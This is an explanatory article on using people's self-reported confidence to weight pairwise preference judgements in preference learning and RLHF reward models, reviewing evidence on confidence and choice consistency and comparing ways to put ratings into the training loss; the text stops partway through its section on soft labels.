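# Using self-reported confidence to weight human preference judgements in interactive learning

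## Learning preferences from noisy answers, and what a confidence rating adds

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program estimates what a person values from their choices. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives everyday examples from food and travel, where a program uses data on which of two dishes someone prefers, or whether they would rather take the train or the car, to predict their other preferences. Chatbots also depend on preference data. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual method, known as RLHF. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between responses to train a reward model (a second network that scores responses), and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

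Some answers are unreliable because people hurry, guess, or can hardly tell the two options apart. One remedy is to ask people how sure they are of each choice and give unsure answers less influence on the estimate. This self-reported confidence rating, c, runs from 0.5 (a guess) to 1 (certain) where the scale allows it.

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) explain in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* that people differ a good deal in how they use a scoring scale, and that even one person's use of it varies from day to day. Comparisons avoid this problem and need little training, though asking for a score out of ten might seem simpler. A confidence rating brings back a scale, and with it some of the problems that comparisons were meant to avoid.

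### The interactive loop

An interactive learner shows a person two options, records their choice, updates its estimate of their utility (a number for how much they value each option) and picks the next pair. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) brought this loop to deep reinforcement learning. A person compared short stretches of an agent's behaviour, and the aim was to get behaviour the person liked from as few questions as possible.

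Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, built a complete system that uses confidence ratings to learn which Xbox controller vibrations people prefer. The vibrations varied in intensity, the balance between two motors, rhythm, and the share of each cycle that a pulse fills. Each of 13 participants completed 40 rounds. In each round, they played two vibrations as often as they liked, chose one, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The program fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every combination of settings an estimated utility and a margin of uncertainty. The model treated answers with lower confidence ratings as noisier. From a sample of candidate pairs, the program chose the next pair that was expected to reduce the uncertainty most. After 40 rounds, which took just under 13 minutes on average, it recommended the vibration with the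 highest estimated utility.

The fitted models then predicted 92.3% of choices on four test pairs per person. This is encouraging for the loop but provides little evidence about the ratings. Most test pairs had a large expected difference, such as best against worst, and no comparison group went through the 40 rounds without giving ratings. Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they set the artificial user's confidence in proportion to the true difference in utility, which guaranteed that its ratings were informative. It is still an open question whether people's ratings are informative.

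### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from a choice, the program needs a rule that connects utilities to answers. Let the utility gap, Δ, be how much more the person values A than B. The Bradley–Terry model, which Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, present as the conventional basis of reward modelling, has the person choose A with probability

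P(A over B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)).

At Δ = 0 the choice is a coin toss. At Δ = 0.2 the person picks A 55% of the time, at Δ = 1 about 73%, and at Δ = 3 about 95%. (Zhang and colleagues used a close relative that replaces σ with the cumulative normal curve, an approach that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk call the differences between the two minor.)

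Write y = +1 when the person chose A and y = −1 when they chose B. The log-likelihood of a set of answers is then the sum, over all comparisons, of

log σ(yΔ),

and fitting the model means finding the utilities that make this sum as large as possible. Programmers usually reverse the sign and call the result a loss, to be made small.

Suppose, for example, that the current estimate is Δ = 0.5, so the model gives A a probability of 0.62, and the person chooses B. The slope of the log-likelihood is +0.62 for B's utility and −0.62 for A's, where 0.62 is the probability the model gave to the option that lost. With a step size of 0.5, B's utility rises by 0.31 and A's falls by 0.31. The gap Δ moves from 0.5 to −0.12, and the probability of A drops from 0.62 to 0.47. If the person had chosen A, the gap would have grown by only 0.38, to 0.88.

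An answer that contradicts the current estimate moves it further than an answer that agrees. This is appropriate if the answer is correct. But once the estimate is reasonably accurate, most mistaken answers will contradict it, so they will move it further than answers that agree.

### Where wrong answers come from

The Bradley–Terry model already predicts inconsistent answers in a near-tie, a pair whose utility gap Δ is close to zero. At Δ = 0.2, the person picks the option they value less 45% of the time. These inconsistencies are useful because they show that the two options are close. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk point out that if every observer gives the same response to a pair, nobody can reliably estimate how far apart the two options are, and they advise comparing options close enough that people sometimes confuse them.

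*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models inattention as a separate second stage. The person first forms a preference that follows the Bradley–Terry model, and then something flips the recorded answer. Someone who presses the wrong button one time in ten will choose even a vastly better option only 90% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model can fit that rate only by setting the gap between the options at about 2.2, however large it really is. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows more generally that when choices do not follow the model, fitting it returns the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the choices people made, including their mistakes.

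Lack of expertise can also cause bad labels, and Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) list it beside fatigue and inattention in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. Unlike the other two, it produces stable errors. A person who cannot follow two proofs may choose the longer one, do the same a week later, and feel quite sure of the choice.

Finally, people may have no settled preference to report. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between two chatbot responses on each of 20 trials and to justify some of their choices. On four of the trials, the justification page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91% of these cases, and some wrote reasons that fitted the rejected text. Wu takes this as evidence that people construct preferences while answering. Poor memory for unfamiliar text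 could partly explain the result, since the page showed only one response and no label. Either explanation makes it harder to treat each answer as a measurement of a fixed preference.

### What "wrong" means without an answer key

When a person says they prefer the softer vibration, the answer can be wrong only if it doesn't match their own lasting preference, because no outside fact can settle what they prefer. An answer's reliability is the probability that it matches the sign of the person's stable utility gap between the two options. Nobody can observe that gap, so researchers use stand-ins, each of which measures something slightly different.

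Researchers can estimate the reliability of answers by asking the same person again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. This repeat agreement is lower than reliability because an error on only one occasion produces a mismatch. If every answer had the same reliability r and errors were independent, repeat agreement would be r² + (1 − r)², and 68% would correspond to a reliability of 80%. Independence is doubtful, though, because a person with a lasting misunderstanding can give the same wrong answer twice, which counts as agreement.

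The experimenter can also assign the utility. In one of its two forms of evaluation, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* uses preferences generated by a known reward function, so what the agent learned can be checked against that function. With human labellers, this only works if they are judging what the reward measures. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human preferences on two datasets from Adroit, a set of simulated robot-hand tasks, contradicted the known reward in 60% and 55% of cases, and calls the labels exceptionally noisy. But purely random labels would contradict the reward only about half the time. To the extent that the higher rates are not due to chance, they suggest that the labellers cared about something the reward leaves out.

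The remaining stand-in is agreement with other people. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two labellers judged which of two answers a described student would prefer. They agreed on 55% of the pairs that were hardest for an AI judge and 82% of the pairs where it was most certain. Agreement makes sense as a measure when there is a shared target, such as the described student, but it is a poor guide for personal taste, since two people can disagree about vibrations and both be reliable.

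### What unreliable answers cost

People in language-model training often start from the estimate that 20 to 40% of preference pairs are noisy, meaning that they disagree with a reference such as expert judgement. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) drew this range from earlier reports in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They then treated a large reward model's scores as the true utility and corrupted its preferences in three ways: random flips, flips that become more likely as the gap between the two scores shrinks, and flips caused by errors in the scores. On each set, they trained a small language model (770 million parameters) with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and counted how often its output beat that of the untuned model.

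Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. The three kinds of noise were about equally damaging at equal rates.

Gao and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by discarding pairs whose confidence fell below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which removed more than half of the data, improved results for the two kinds of noise that depend on the reward gap. The filter did not help with random flips, because flipped pairs were as likely to pass as any others. Gao and colleagues did not ask people for their confidence but computed it as σ(Δ) from the true reward model, which a real project would not have. A person's own rating might at least catch some mistakes that a gap-based score cannot, if the person notices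 them.

Later measurements agree that label noise does harm but differ widely on how much. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), the win rate of ordinary DPO on school mathematics problems fell from 58.7% with clean labels to 42.1% with 30% of labels flipped. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), DPO trained with 40% flipped labels still beat its starting model about 62% of the time, according to both GPT-5 and three human annotators. The tasks and opponents differ, so neither figure shows how much harm a given level of noise causes in general.

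Wu's experiments suggest that accuracy can understate the damage wrong labels do to a reward model. Flipping about 16% of labels halved the average score margin between preferred and rejected responses in a small model, and flipping about 33% did so in a larger one, but flipping 10% lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Wu also found that flipping the closest 30% of pairs did far more harm than flipping the clearest 30%. This is limited evidence for distrusting near-ties, because Wu reversed every label in that group, whereas a person who is truly undecided would get about half of them "right".

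### Confidence, strength, indifference and ignorance

A single question cannot capture both how strongly someone prefers an option and how sure they are of that preference. Suppose a traveller is choosing between trains. If two tickets are for the same seat and one is fifty cents cheaper, she is certain which she prefers but hardly cares. If she is choosing between two routes through a country she has never visited, she may think the mountain route is much better but not be at all sure. If two seats are identical, she is indifferent and sure of it. If two timetables are in a script she cannot read, she has no basis for an answer.

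Preference strength is how much better she says the chosen option is. It is small for the cheap ticket and large for the mountain route, while her confidence is higher for the ticket than for the route. Strength and confidence are easy to confuse because, under the Bradley–Terry model, a larger gap between options makes the answer more reliable, so in many datasets the two will rise together.

The common question formats each record part of this:

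| Format | Possible answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A or B | Guesses look the same as firm choices |
| Choice with a tie | A, B, or "about equal" | How strong or how sure the other answers are |
| Graded preference | From "A much better" to "B much better" | How sure the person is |
| Choice with confidence | A or B, then a rating from "very unsure" to "very sure" | How much better the choice is, and why the person is unsure |
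| Choice with an opt-out | A, B, or "I cannot judge" | Ties, and how sure the given answers are |

Researchers disagree about whether to offer a tie option. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise against it because it complicates the modelling. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026), in which listeners compare processed recordings of speech, offers a "no preference" option, arguing that ties tend to give more precise results but acknowledging that their effect is still debated. It also measures separately whether listeners can tell the recordings apart, which is sensible because a person can hear a difference and still have no preference.

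Coding the answers as numbers can blur these distinctions again. *Multi-Type Preference Learning* (2024) records an explicit preference as 0 or 1 and an "equal" answer as 0.5. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that left, right and equal don't show how much a person prefers an option, and lets people answer anywhere between 0 and 1, with values nearer the middle for weaker preferences. If a project also records a pure guess as 0.5, the traveller's answer about two identical seats and her guess between two unreadable timetables become the same data point, though only the first provides information about her utilities. *PLC-DPO* (2026) preserves at least some of these distinctions by giving every pair separate weights for being clean, flipped or tied.

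### Why an unsure answer might count for less

In the earlier update, the person chose B against an estimated gap of 0.5 in favour of A. If they add that they were close to guessing, the program could multiply that answer's contribution by 0.3, a multiplier known as a loss weight. The gap would then shrink by 0.19 instead of 0.62, leaving A ahead by 0.31. This prevents most of the damage if the answer was a slip, but if it was sound, the program will need two or three more like it to shift the gap as far as one answer at full weight would have.

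Whether that is a good trade depends first on whether people give low ratings to their unreliable answers. There is reason to doubt this, since a distracted person may not notice a mistake, and someone who lacks the relevant knowledge may not realize it. Wu's participants, for example, defended choices they had not made.

Even if the ratings are accurate, weighting answers by them may be the wrong way to use them. When someone is unsure because they value the two options almost equally, the low rating is evidence that Δ is small. The program is trying to estimate Δ, and reducing the answer's influence discards that evidence. And if people tend to feel surer when choosing one kind of option than another, the weights will favour that kind of option in the estimate, even if every rating is honest.

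## How well stated confidence predicts reliable answers

If confidence ratings track reliability, people who are asked again should repeat their confident answers more often than their unsure ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the source of the 68.0% repeat agreement reported earlier, comes close to testing this. Participants rated the strength of each preference, and ten later returned to choose again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

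The participants rated how strongly they preferred a response, though, and were not asked how sure they were. The evidence is also weak. With so few comparisons, the 95% interval around the 15-point difference runs from about −7 to +37 points, even before allowing for each person having contributed several comparisons. The scale may also produce part of the difference. Participants could answer "about the same", and anyone who switched to that answer when they returned no longer preferred the same response. That switch is one step from "slightly better" but two steps from "much better".

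If the rates are roughly right, the earlier formula linking repeat agreement to reliability gives about 71% for slight preferences and 85% for strong ones. The researchers built and tested their reward model on only the "much better" answers, which left 291 of the 673 pairs where someone had expressed a preference. If about seven in ten of the slight preferences pointed the right way, this filter discarded a lot of useful data.

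### Choosing between the same snacks twice

The best evidence on confidence itself comes from laboratory experiments with food. De Martino, Fleming and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence in value-based choice*, asked people who had fasted for four hours to choose between pairs of snacks while lying in a brain scanner. Each person made 340 choices, seeing every pair twice with left and right swapped. After each choice, they moved a slider to show how confident they were that it was the right one for them. Later they bid up to £3 for each snack in an auction whose rules made it sensible to bid exactly what the snack was worth to them. They then had to stay for another hour and could eat only what they had bought.

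The 20 people in the final analysis reversed 14.7% of their choices the second time. On a scale from 0 to 500, their initial confidence averaged 211 for the choices they later reversed and 340 for those they repeated. This difference is large and in the direction a weighting scheme needs. Under the same assumptions as before, this reversal rate corresponds to a reliability of about 92%, so these participants made far fewer unreliable choices than the people comparing chatbot responses.

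Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues (2017), in *Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions*, found the same pattern. People were more likely to change their minds about choices they had made with low confidence, especially if their ratings were generally accurate. Confident choices also produced fewer circles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. De Martino and Fleming worked on both experiments, so the replication is not fully independent. However, Bulley et al. (2022), in *Intertemporal choice reflects value comparison rather than self-control*, found that people choosing between sooner and later rewards also changed their minds more often about decisions they had made with less confidence. A manipulation meant to make participants more patient affected those decisions more too. So a low rating may also mean that a different framing of the question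 could have changed the answer.

The snack experiment probably somewhat overstates how useful confidence ratings would be in practice. De Martino and colleagues started with 28 people and excluded four for moving their heads in the scanner, three for choosing erratically, and one for using too little of the confidence scale. A company collecting preferences from its customers will have erratic choosers and people who give every answer the same rating, and their answers are the hardest to weight.

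### Does the rating add anything to the utility gap?

A low confidence rating can predict a reversal because the person likes both snacks about equally, and the preference model already predicts inconsistent answers for such near-ties. It can also predict a reversal because the person clearly prefers one snack but wavered or lost concentration on that occasion. Only the second kind of low rating identifies an answer that is noisier than the model predicts.

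De Martino and colleagues argue that confidence reflects more than the difference between a person's bids for two snacks. That difference explained only 17.7% of the variation in confidence on average, and confidence still predicted reversals after they accounted for it. When the difference in bids was the same, people chose the snack with their higher bid more often if they were confident. Including confidence improved the model of choices for 19 of the 20 participants.

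They explain this with a race model. Evidence for each snack builds up with random fluctuations, and the person chooses whichever snack reaches a threshold first. Confidence is the chosen snack's lead over the other at that moment. Two races with the same starting values can end with different leads by chance, and a bigger lead makes it more likely that the better snack won. On this account, people can partly sense the noise in their own comparisons.

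Confidence may, however, predict consistency beyond the value gap simply because bids are a noisy measure of value. Suppose someone bids £1 for each of two chocolate bars but prefers one of them. They will choose that bar confidently both times, and their confidence will reflect a difference in value that their bids missed. One of the paper's results fits this explanation. For 19 of the 20 participants, the two confidence ratings for the same pair were correlated even after the analysis allowed for the difference in bids. A momentary lapse would not affect both ratings, so at least some of the extra information in them must concern something lasting about the pair.

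Confidence may also depend on how well people know the items. *Confidence in Evaluations and Value-Based Decisions Reflects Variation in Experienced Values* argues that people are less confident about things whose value has varied in their experience, such as a restaurant that was excellent once and terrible the next. Two preregistered experiments that manipulated this variation supported the idea. In *Considering What We Know and What We Don’t Know*, people's choices between two items matched their earlier ratings more closely when they had been confident in both ratings.

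A program could ask people how confident they are in their valuations of the items or in their choice between them. De Martino and colleagues collected both ratings, and confidence in the choice explained people's decisions better than confidence in their bids for the items. This favours asking about the choice, which also takes less effort when there are many items, but the evidence is a single experiment with 20 people.

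### Larger surveys give a less consistent picture

For decades, survey economists have asked respondents how certain they are of their answers, to learn whether people mean what they say about goods that have no market. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents repeatedly choose between options described by their features, such as two cancer screening programmes with different risks and costs. Researchers then estimate how much weight people give each feature and how noisy their choices are.

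*Choice certainty and deliberative thinking in discrete choice experiments* (Regier, Sicsic and Watson, 2019) reviews earlier experiments on certainty. In all three that tested certainty against consistency, people's choices were less noisy when they felt more certain. In all four that examined the utility gap between options, certainty was higher when the gap was larger. In one of these four, described in *Are there specific design elements of choice experiments and types of people* (Hensher, Rose and Beck, 2012), respondents rated their certainty from 0 to 10 after every choice. Women and older people also gave lower ratings, and people with higher incomes gave higher ones. A rating therefore depends partly on who gives it, which matters when a program compares ratings between people.

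Regier and colleagues did not find the link between confidence and consistency in two surveys of their own. In one, 812 women in France each made eight choices about breast cancer screening. In the other, 1,200 Canadians each made 16 choices about which incidental findings from genetic testing they would want to receive. Respondents rated their confidence in every choice from 0 to 10. Higher ratings were not associated with a statistically significant reduction in noise in either survey.

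Variation in a person's certainty ratings did predict noise. Regier and colleagues took respondents whose average certainty was above 8 and divided them into the "variably certain" and the "constantly certain", according to whether their ratings varied more or less than was typical for that group. The variably certain made the most consistent choices in the French survey. The constantly certain, about a fifth of the sample in each country, made some of the least consistent. Regier and colleagues interpret this as a difference in effort, since someone who thinks about every question should find some harder than others.

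The French survey checked this with one extra question, in which one screening programme was better than the other on three features and equal on the rest. Of the variably certain, 94.7% chose the better programme, compared with 76.5% of the constantly certain. But respondents could also decline screening, and 29 of the 166 constantly certain women had declined it in every choice, compared with one of the 131 variably certain. Regier and colleagues note that such women systematically failed the check. Without them, the pass rates are about 95% for the variably certain and 93% for the constantly certain, so most of the difference comes from women who consistently refused screening.

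A woman who never wants screening and is always certain of it may be answering reliably. Her answers look noisy in the main analysis because that model assumes everyone has the same preferences, and her refusals don't fit the average. Regier and colleagues acknowledge that this type of model cannot separate noise from differences in preferences. When they used a model that let preferences vary, the share of the always-certain respondents' estimated preferences that went in the expected direction rose from 63% to 88% in France and from 80% to 100% in Canada.

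Differences in method also help to reconcile the surveys with the snack experiment. De Martino and colleagues compared each person's confident choices with their unsure ones, using that person's own bids. The surveys pooled ratings from hundreds of people, measured consistency against a shared set of preferences, and never repeated a question to see whether the answer changed. If some people give ratings near 9 and others near 6, pooling could easily hide a useful signal within each person.

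When Regier and colleagues gave more weight to respondents with higher average certainty, their estimates of what people would pay became less precise and less plausible. Taking the variability of the ratings into account improved the estimates. A program that weights its users by average certainty could have the same problem. Weighting can also shift the estimates towards the tastes of more certain respondents. Mattmann, Logar and Brouwer (2019), in *Choice certainty, consistency, and monotonicity in discrete choice experiments*, found significant differences in choice behaviour between certain and uncertain respondents.

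### Comparing answers with real purchases

Economists can also test reliability without repeating questions, by asking people whether they would pay a given price for something and comparing the answers with what people actually pay. Regier and colleagues report that the match improves in simple yes-or-no surveys when researchers count only the most certain answers. Results from choice experiments conflict. Ready and colleagues found that hypothetical and real payments matched closely once they recoded answers rated below 7 out of 10 for certainty. Beck and colleagues used a threshold of 9 and found that recoding made the mismatch worse, while reweighting had no effect.

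Even the successful uses of stated confidence may not transfer to preference learning. People asked about a hypothetical purchase tend to say yes too often, so an unsure "yes" is more likely to be wrong than an unsure "no", and researchers can correct the bias by changing unsure yeses to noes. When people choose between two vibrations or two chatbot responses, there is no general reason to expect unsure answers to err in one direction, and reversing them would usually add errors.

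### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence ratings can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the observed rate of reliable answers. If someone is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they rate at 0.8 are reliable. Discrimination is how well the ratings separate reliable answers from unreliable ones, regardless of the average rating.

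Imagine three people who each answer 100 comparisons, with 75 reliable answers each:

| Person | Stated confidence | Number of answers | Reliable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.60 | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Ana | 0.90 | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Ben | 0.90 | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Ben | 0.99 | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Chloe | 0.75 | 100 | 75 (75%) |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, and her ratings help show which of her answers to trust. Ben is badly overconfident, but his ratings sort his answers by reliability exactly as well as Ana's sort hers. Chloe is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings are useless for deciding which of her answers to trust.

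A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen reliable answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen unreliable one, counting ties as half. It is 0.70 for Ana and Ben, and 0.50 for Chloe, which is the same as chance.

Weighting needs discrimination first because it works by giving some answers more influence than others. If the program multiplies all of Chloe's answers by 0.75, every part of her log-likelihood shrinks by the same factor, and the utilities that fit her answers best stay where they were. (In a model with a prior, or one that pools her answers with other people's, her answers would lose influence as a group, but the program still could not tell her good answers from her bad ones.)

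Ben's problem is easier to fix. His ratings of 0.90 and 0.99 are so close that using them directly as weights would make almost no difference. But if repeating some of his questions shows that his "0.90" answers are reliable only 60% of the time, the program can convert his ratings into Ana's. No conversion will help with Chloe's ratings, because they are all the same.

By this measure, the distinction between "slightly" and "much" better in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* scores 0.58 at separating repeated answers from changed ones, which is only a little better than chance. However, some answers may have changed because the second one was a mistake.

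De Martino and colleagues measured discrimination differently. For each person, they fitted two curves showing how choices depended on the difference in bids, one for when the person was confident and one for when the person was unsure. The more informative someone's ratings are, the steeper the confident curve will be compared with the unsure one. The difference in steepness varied between people, and they reproduced this variation in simulations by adding noise to the reported confidence while leaving the choices unchanged. Someone can therefore choose well and still be bad at knowing when they have done so.

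Developers could run this kind of check on existing preference data that includes confidence ratings and repeated judgements. For *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) collected 4,027 comparisons of computer-generated music from 31 annotators, who judged musical quality and fit to the instructions and rated their confidence in each vote from 1 to 5. Three annotators then judged 500 of the pairs again and agreed with the original labels 75.2% of the time on quality and 75.0% on fit. These overall rates do not show whether confident votes held up better than unsure ones, but sorting the 500 pairs by their original confidence ratings would be an easy way to find out. This would mostly test agreement between people, so the result would be more useful for fit to the instructions than for musical quality.

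### When confidence misleads

People can be confident in a wrong answer if the same thing misleads most of them. Asher Koriat studied questions with correct answers and found that people tend to be more confident when they choose the majority answer, whether or not it is correct. The majority answer is usually correct, so confidence seems to predict accuracy. But when most people are wrong, they tend to be more confident than those who are right. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) found that the link between confidence and performance varies across tasks, so confidence ratings that predict reliable answers to one kind of question may not do so for another.

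How far this applies to preferences depends on what the person is judging. If labellers compare two chatbot answers for accuracy, there is a correct choice, and Koriat's problem applies in full. A fluent but false answer could persuade most of them, and weighting by confidence would then strengthen the mistake. Repeating the question would not expose the error if they made it consistently. If someone is choosing a snack for themselves, the majority's opinion does not determine which one is better for them. The closest equivalent error would be confidently picking the familiar brand every time when they would prefer the other one if they tried it.

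Confidence may also cause some of the repeat agreement that researchers use to validate it. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* describes a perceptual experiment that slightly raised people's confidence without making their judgements more accurate. The more a participant's confidence rose, the more their changes of mind tended to fall (r = −0.69). If the same happens with preferences, people will repeat confident answers partly because they felt confident the first time. A long gap before the repeat should reduce this effect, because people forget how they felt, but the snack experiment repeated its pairs in a single visit.

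When people repeat a choice, they can settle into a habit without getting any closer to an outside standard. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) had people make the same choices between gambles several times. Their choices became more consistent but did not shift toward the gamble with the higher average payoff. People may have good reasons to ignore average payoffs, such as a dislike of risk.

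Conversely, a changed answer may be sound. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reanalysed data from 30 people who chose repeatedly among 60 snacks and found that the value they placed on items shifted within a single session. Someone who picks crisps at the start and chocolate at the end may have been right both times. Researchers can tell a correction from a mistake only in tasks with a correct answer. For example, *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* studied four people who judged the direction of moving dots and found that they were more likely to change a decision when it was wrong.

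The setting can also shift confidence. In *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning*, people learned by trial and error which options were better, and they reported lower confidence when trying to avoid losses than when trying to make gains. Similarly, a labeller picking the less bad of two poor chatbot responses might feel unsure even if the choice is easy. A program that weights judgements by confidence would then learn too little about what people want to avoid.

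Other evidence, however, makes the failure of Wu's participants to object to swapped choices look less serious. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that people in this kind of experiment are more likely to speak up about a swap if they were confident in the original choice. When asked afterwards, participants turned out to have noticed swaps even in choices they had been unsure about, and some had kept quiet. Many who accept a swapped choice may therefore have had only a weak preference and been willing to change their minds, which a low confidence rating would have shown.

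### What the question actually asks

Researchers word the confidence question differently, which affects what the answers mean. De Martino and colleagues asked whether the choice was "the right one for you". Hensher and colleagues asked car buyers in Sydney to rate from 1 to 10 how sure they were that they would make the same choice in a real market. A buyer might be certain which of three cars is best but give a low rating because they doubt they would buy any of them. Certainty in that survey did depend on how many of the cars people found acceptable and on how the cars compared with the one they already knew.

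Some ratings seem to express approval more than certainty. Hensher and colleagues describe a survey about paying extra for wind power in which people gave higher certainty ratings if they liked the idea of wind power or often donated to environmental causes. They also list motives that could distort a rating, such as wanting to appear consistent or exaggerating to influence the outcome. Such exaggeration is unlikely when someone is choosing a vibration for their own controller, but more plausible when users share a system and know that confident answers have more influence on it.

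The answer scale also matters. Regier and colleagues note that some surveys offer phrases such as "definitely sure" and "probably sure", while others use numbers from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10 and label only the two ends. None of these formats defines the middle ratings for the respondent, so a 3 out of 5 is not a probability of 0.6, and a program has to learn from repeated questions how reliable answers with that rating are. A question with a checkable answer would make this easier, such as "If we asked you again next week, how likely is it that you would choose the same option?" The developer could then repeat some of the questions a week later and compare people's predictions with what they chose.

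## Five ways to put a rating into the training objective

After a developer has checked that a person's ratings separate their reliable answers from their unreliable ones, and has written each rating as a confidence c from 0.5 to 1, the program still needs a rule for using c. Without ratings, a choice of A adds log σ(Δ) to the log-likelihood and pushes the estimated gap up by 1 − σ(Δ), the probability that the model gave to B. (A choice of B works the same way with the options swapped.) The developer can alter the log-likelihood term in at least five ways, each of which gives the same rating a different meaning.

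The same example applies to all five methods. The program currently estimates that the person values A more than B by Δ = 0.5, and the person chooses A. As before, an unrated choice of A gives a push of 0.38, which increases Δ by 0.38. The example compares confidence ratings of 0.55 (close to a guess), 0.75 and 0.95.

### A loss weight

The developer can multiply the answer's term by a number that depends on the rating:

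w(c) · log σ(Δ), with a push of w(c) · (1 − σ(Δ)).

In the fit, a weight of 0.5 counts as half an answer and a weight of 3 counts as three identical answers. A convenient choice is w(c) = 2c − 1, which gives a guess no weight and a certain answer full weight. The three ratings then get weights of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90, and the pushes are 0.04, 0.19 and 0.34.

A rough argument supports 2c − 1. If someone gives a considered answer half the time and tosses a coin otherwise, and their considered answers are always right, they are right 75% of the time. So an answer with a reliability of 0.75 is worth half a considered answer, which matches 2c − 1 = 0.5. The argument ignores the inconsistency that the Bradley–Terry model already predicts when two options are close.

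Discarding unsure answers is a special case of weighting in which the weight is 1 at or above a threshold and 0 below it. With a threshold of 0.7, the three pushes become 0, 0.38 and 0.38. This is easy because it leaves the training code unchanged, but an answer rated 0.69 is dropped while one rated 0.71 gets full weight. It also discards many informative near-ties.

Weighting by confidence changes only how much an answer counts, so a vote for A can never lower A's lead, however unsure the person was. Weighting therefore makes sense if a low rating is weak evidence of how far apart the two options are, and if people are not generally more confident when they choose one kind of option.

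### A confidence-dependent scale

The rating can instead change how closely choices follow utilities:

log σ(β(c)Δ), with a push of β(c) · (1 − σ(β(c)Δ)).

At β = 1 this is the ordinary model. At β = 0.5, the options have to be twice as far apart in utility to produce the same choice probability, and at β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either option. The formula is right if the person's utilities stay fixed while the noise in their comparisons varies, and if low confidence marks the noisier comparisons. Zhang and colleagues made these assumptions in their vibration study. The surveys were, in effect, trying to estimate β(c) when they tested whether people's choices were less noisy when they felt more certain.

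With β(c) = 2c − 1, the pushes are 0.05, 0.22 and 0.35, almost the same as with a loss weight. The two methods differ more when the gap is large. If A already leads by 4 and the person chooses A with a confidence of 0.55, the loss weight gives a push of 0.002, because the model predicted A with high probability. The scale gives a push of 0.04, about twenty times as much. With β at 0.1, the predicted probability of choosing A is only 60% even with a lead of 4, so another vote for A is treated as evidence of a larger lead. A long run of unsure votes for the same option can therefore make the estimated gap much larger.

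### A flip model

In this formula the rating gives the chance that the program recorded the answer the person meant to give:

log [cσ(Δ) + (1 − c)σ(−Δ)].

As in *When Human Preferences Flip*, a person first forms a preference, and a slip may then reverse their answer. Here, the slip has probability 1 − c. A recorded vote for A is either a real vote for A or a reversed vote for B. In the example with c = 0.75, the probability of recording a vote for A is 0.75 × 0.62 + 0.25 × 0.38 = 0.56.

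The push is

(2c − 1) · σ(Δ)σ(−Δ) / [cσ(Δ) + (1 − c)σ(−Δ)],

which comes to 0.05, 0.21 and 0.35 for the three ratings. This expression is easier to understand as a loss weight that the program revises after seeing the answer. Reversing an answer with probability 1 − c has the same effect as replacing it with a coin toss with probability 2(1 − c), so the program begins by giving the answer a probability of 2c − 1 of being genuine. If the answer agrees with the current estimate, that probability goes up. If it contradicts the estimate, the probability goes down. The push is the revised probability times the ordinary push. At c = 0.75 the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and 0.55 × 0.38 = 0.21.

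The revision has a large effect on surprising answers. If A leads by 4 and the person chooses B with a confidence of 0.75, the probability that the answer is genuine falls from 0.50 to 0.03, so the answer barely changes the estimate. This limits the effect of slips when the estimate is good, but it is risky early in learning, when the program may have the wrong option well ahead and would discount the answers that could correct it.

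In the formula, c is the probability that the rater made no slip, whereas reliability also includes inconsistency from near-ties. Δ already accounts for that inconsistency, so if someone feels unsure because two options are almost equally good, entering their low rating as c counts it twice. Questions such as "Did you read both responses fully?" would come closer to measuring c than "How sure are you?"

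### A soft label

A soft label replaces the definite choice with a target between 0 and 1:

c · log σ(Δ) + (1 − c) · log σ(−Δ), with a push of c − σ(Δ).

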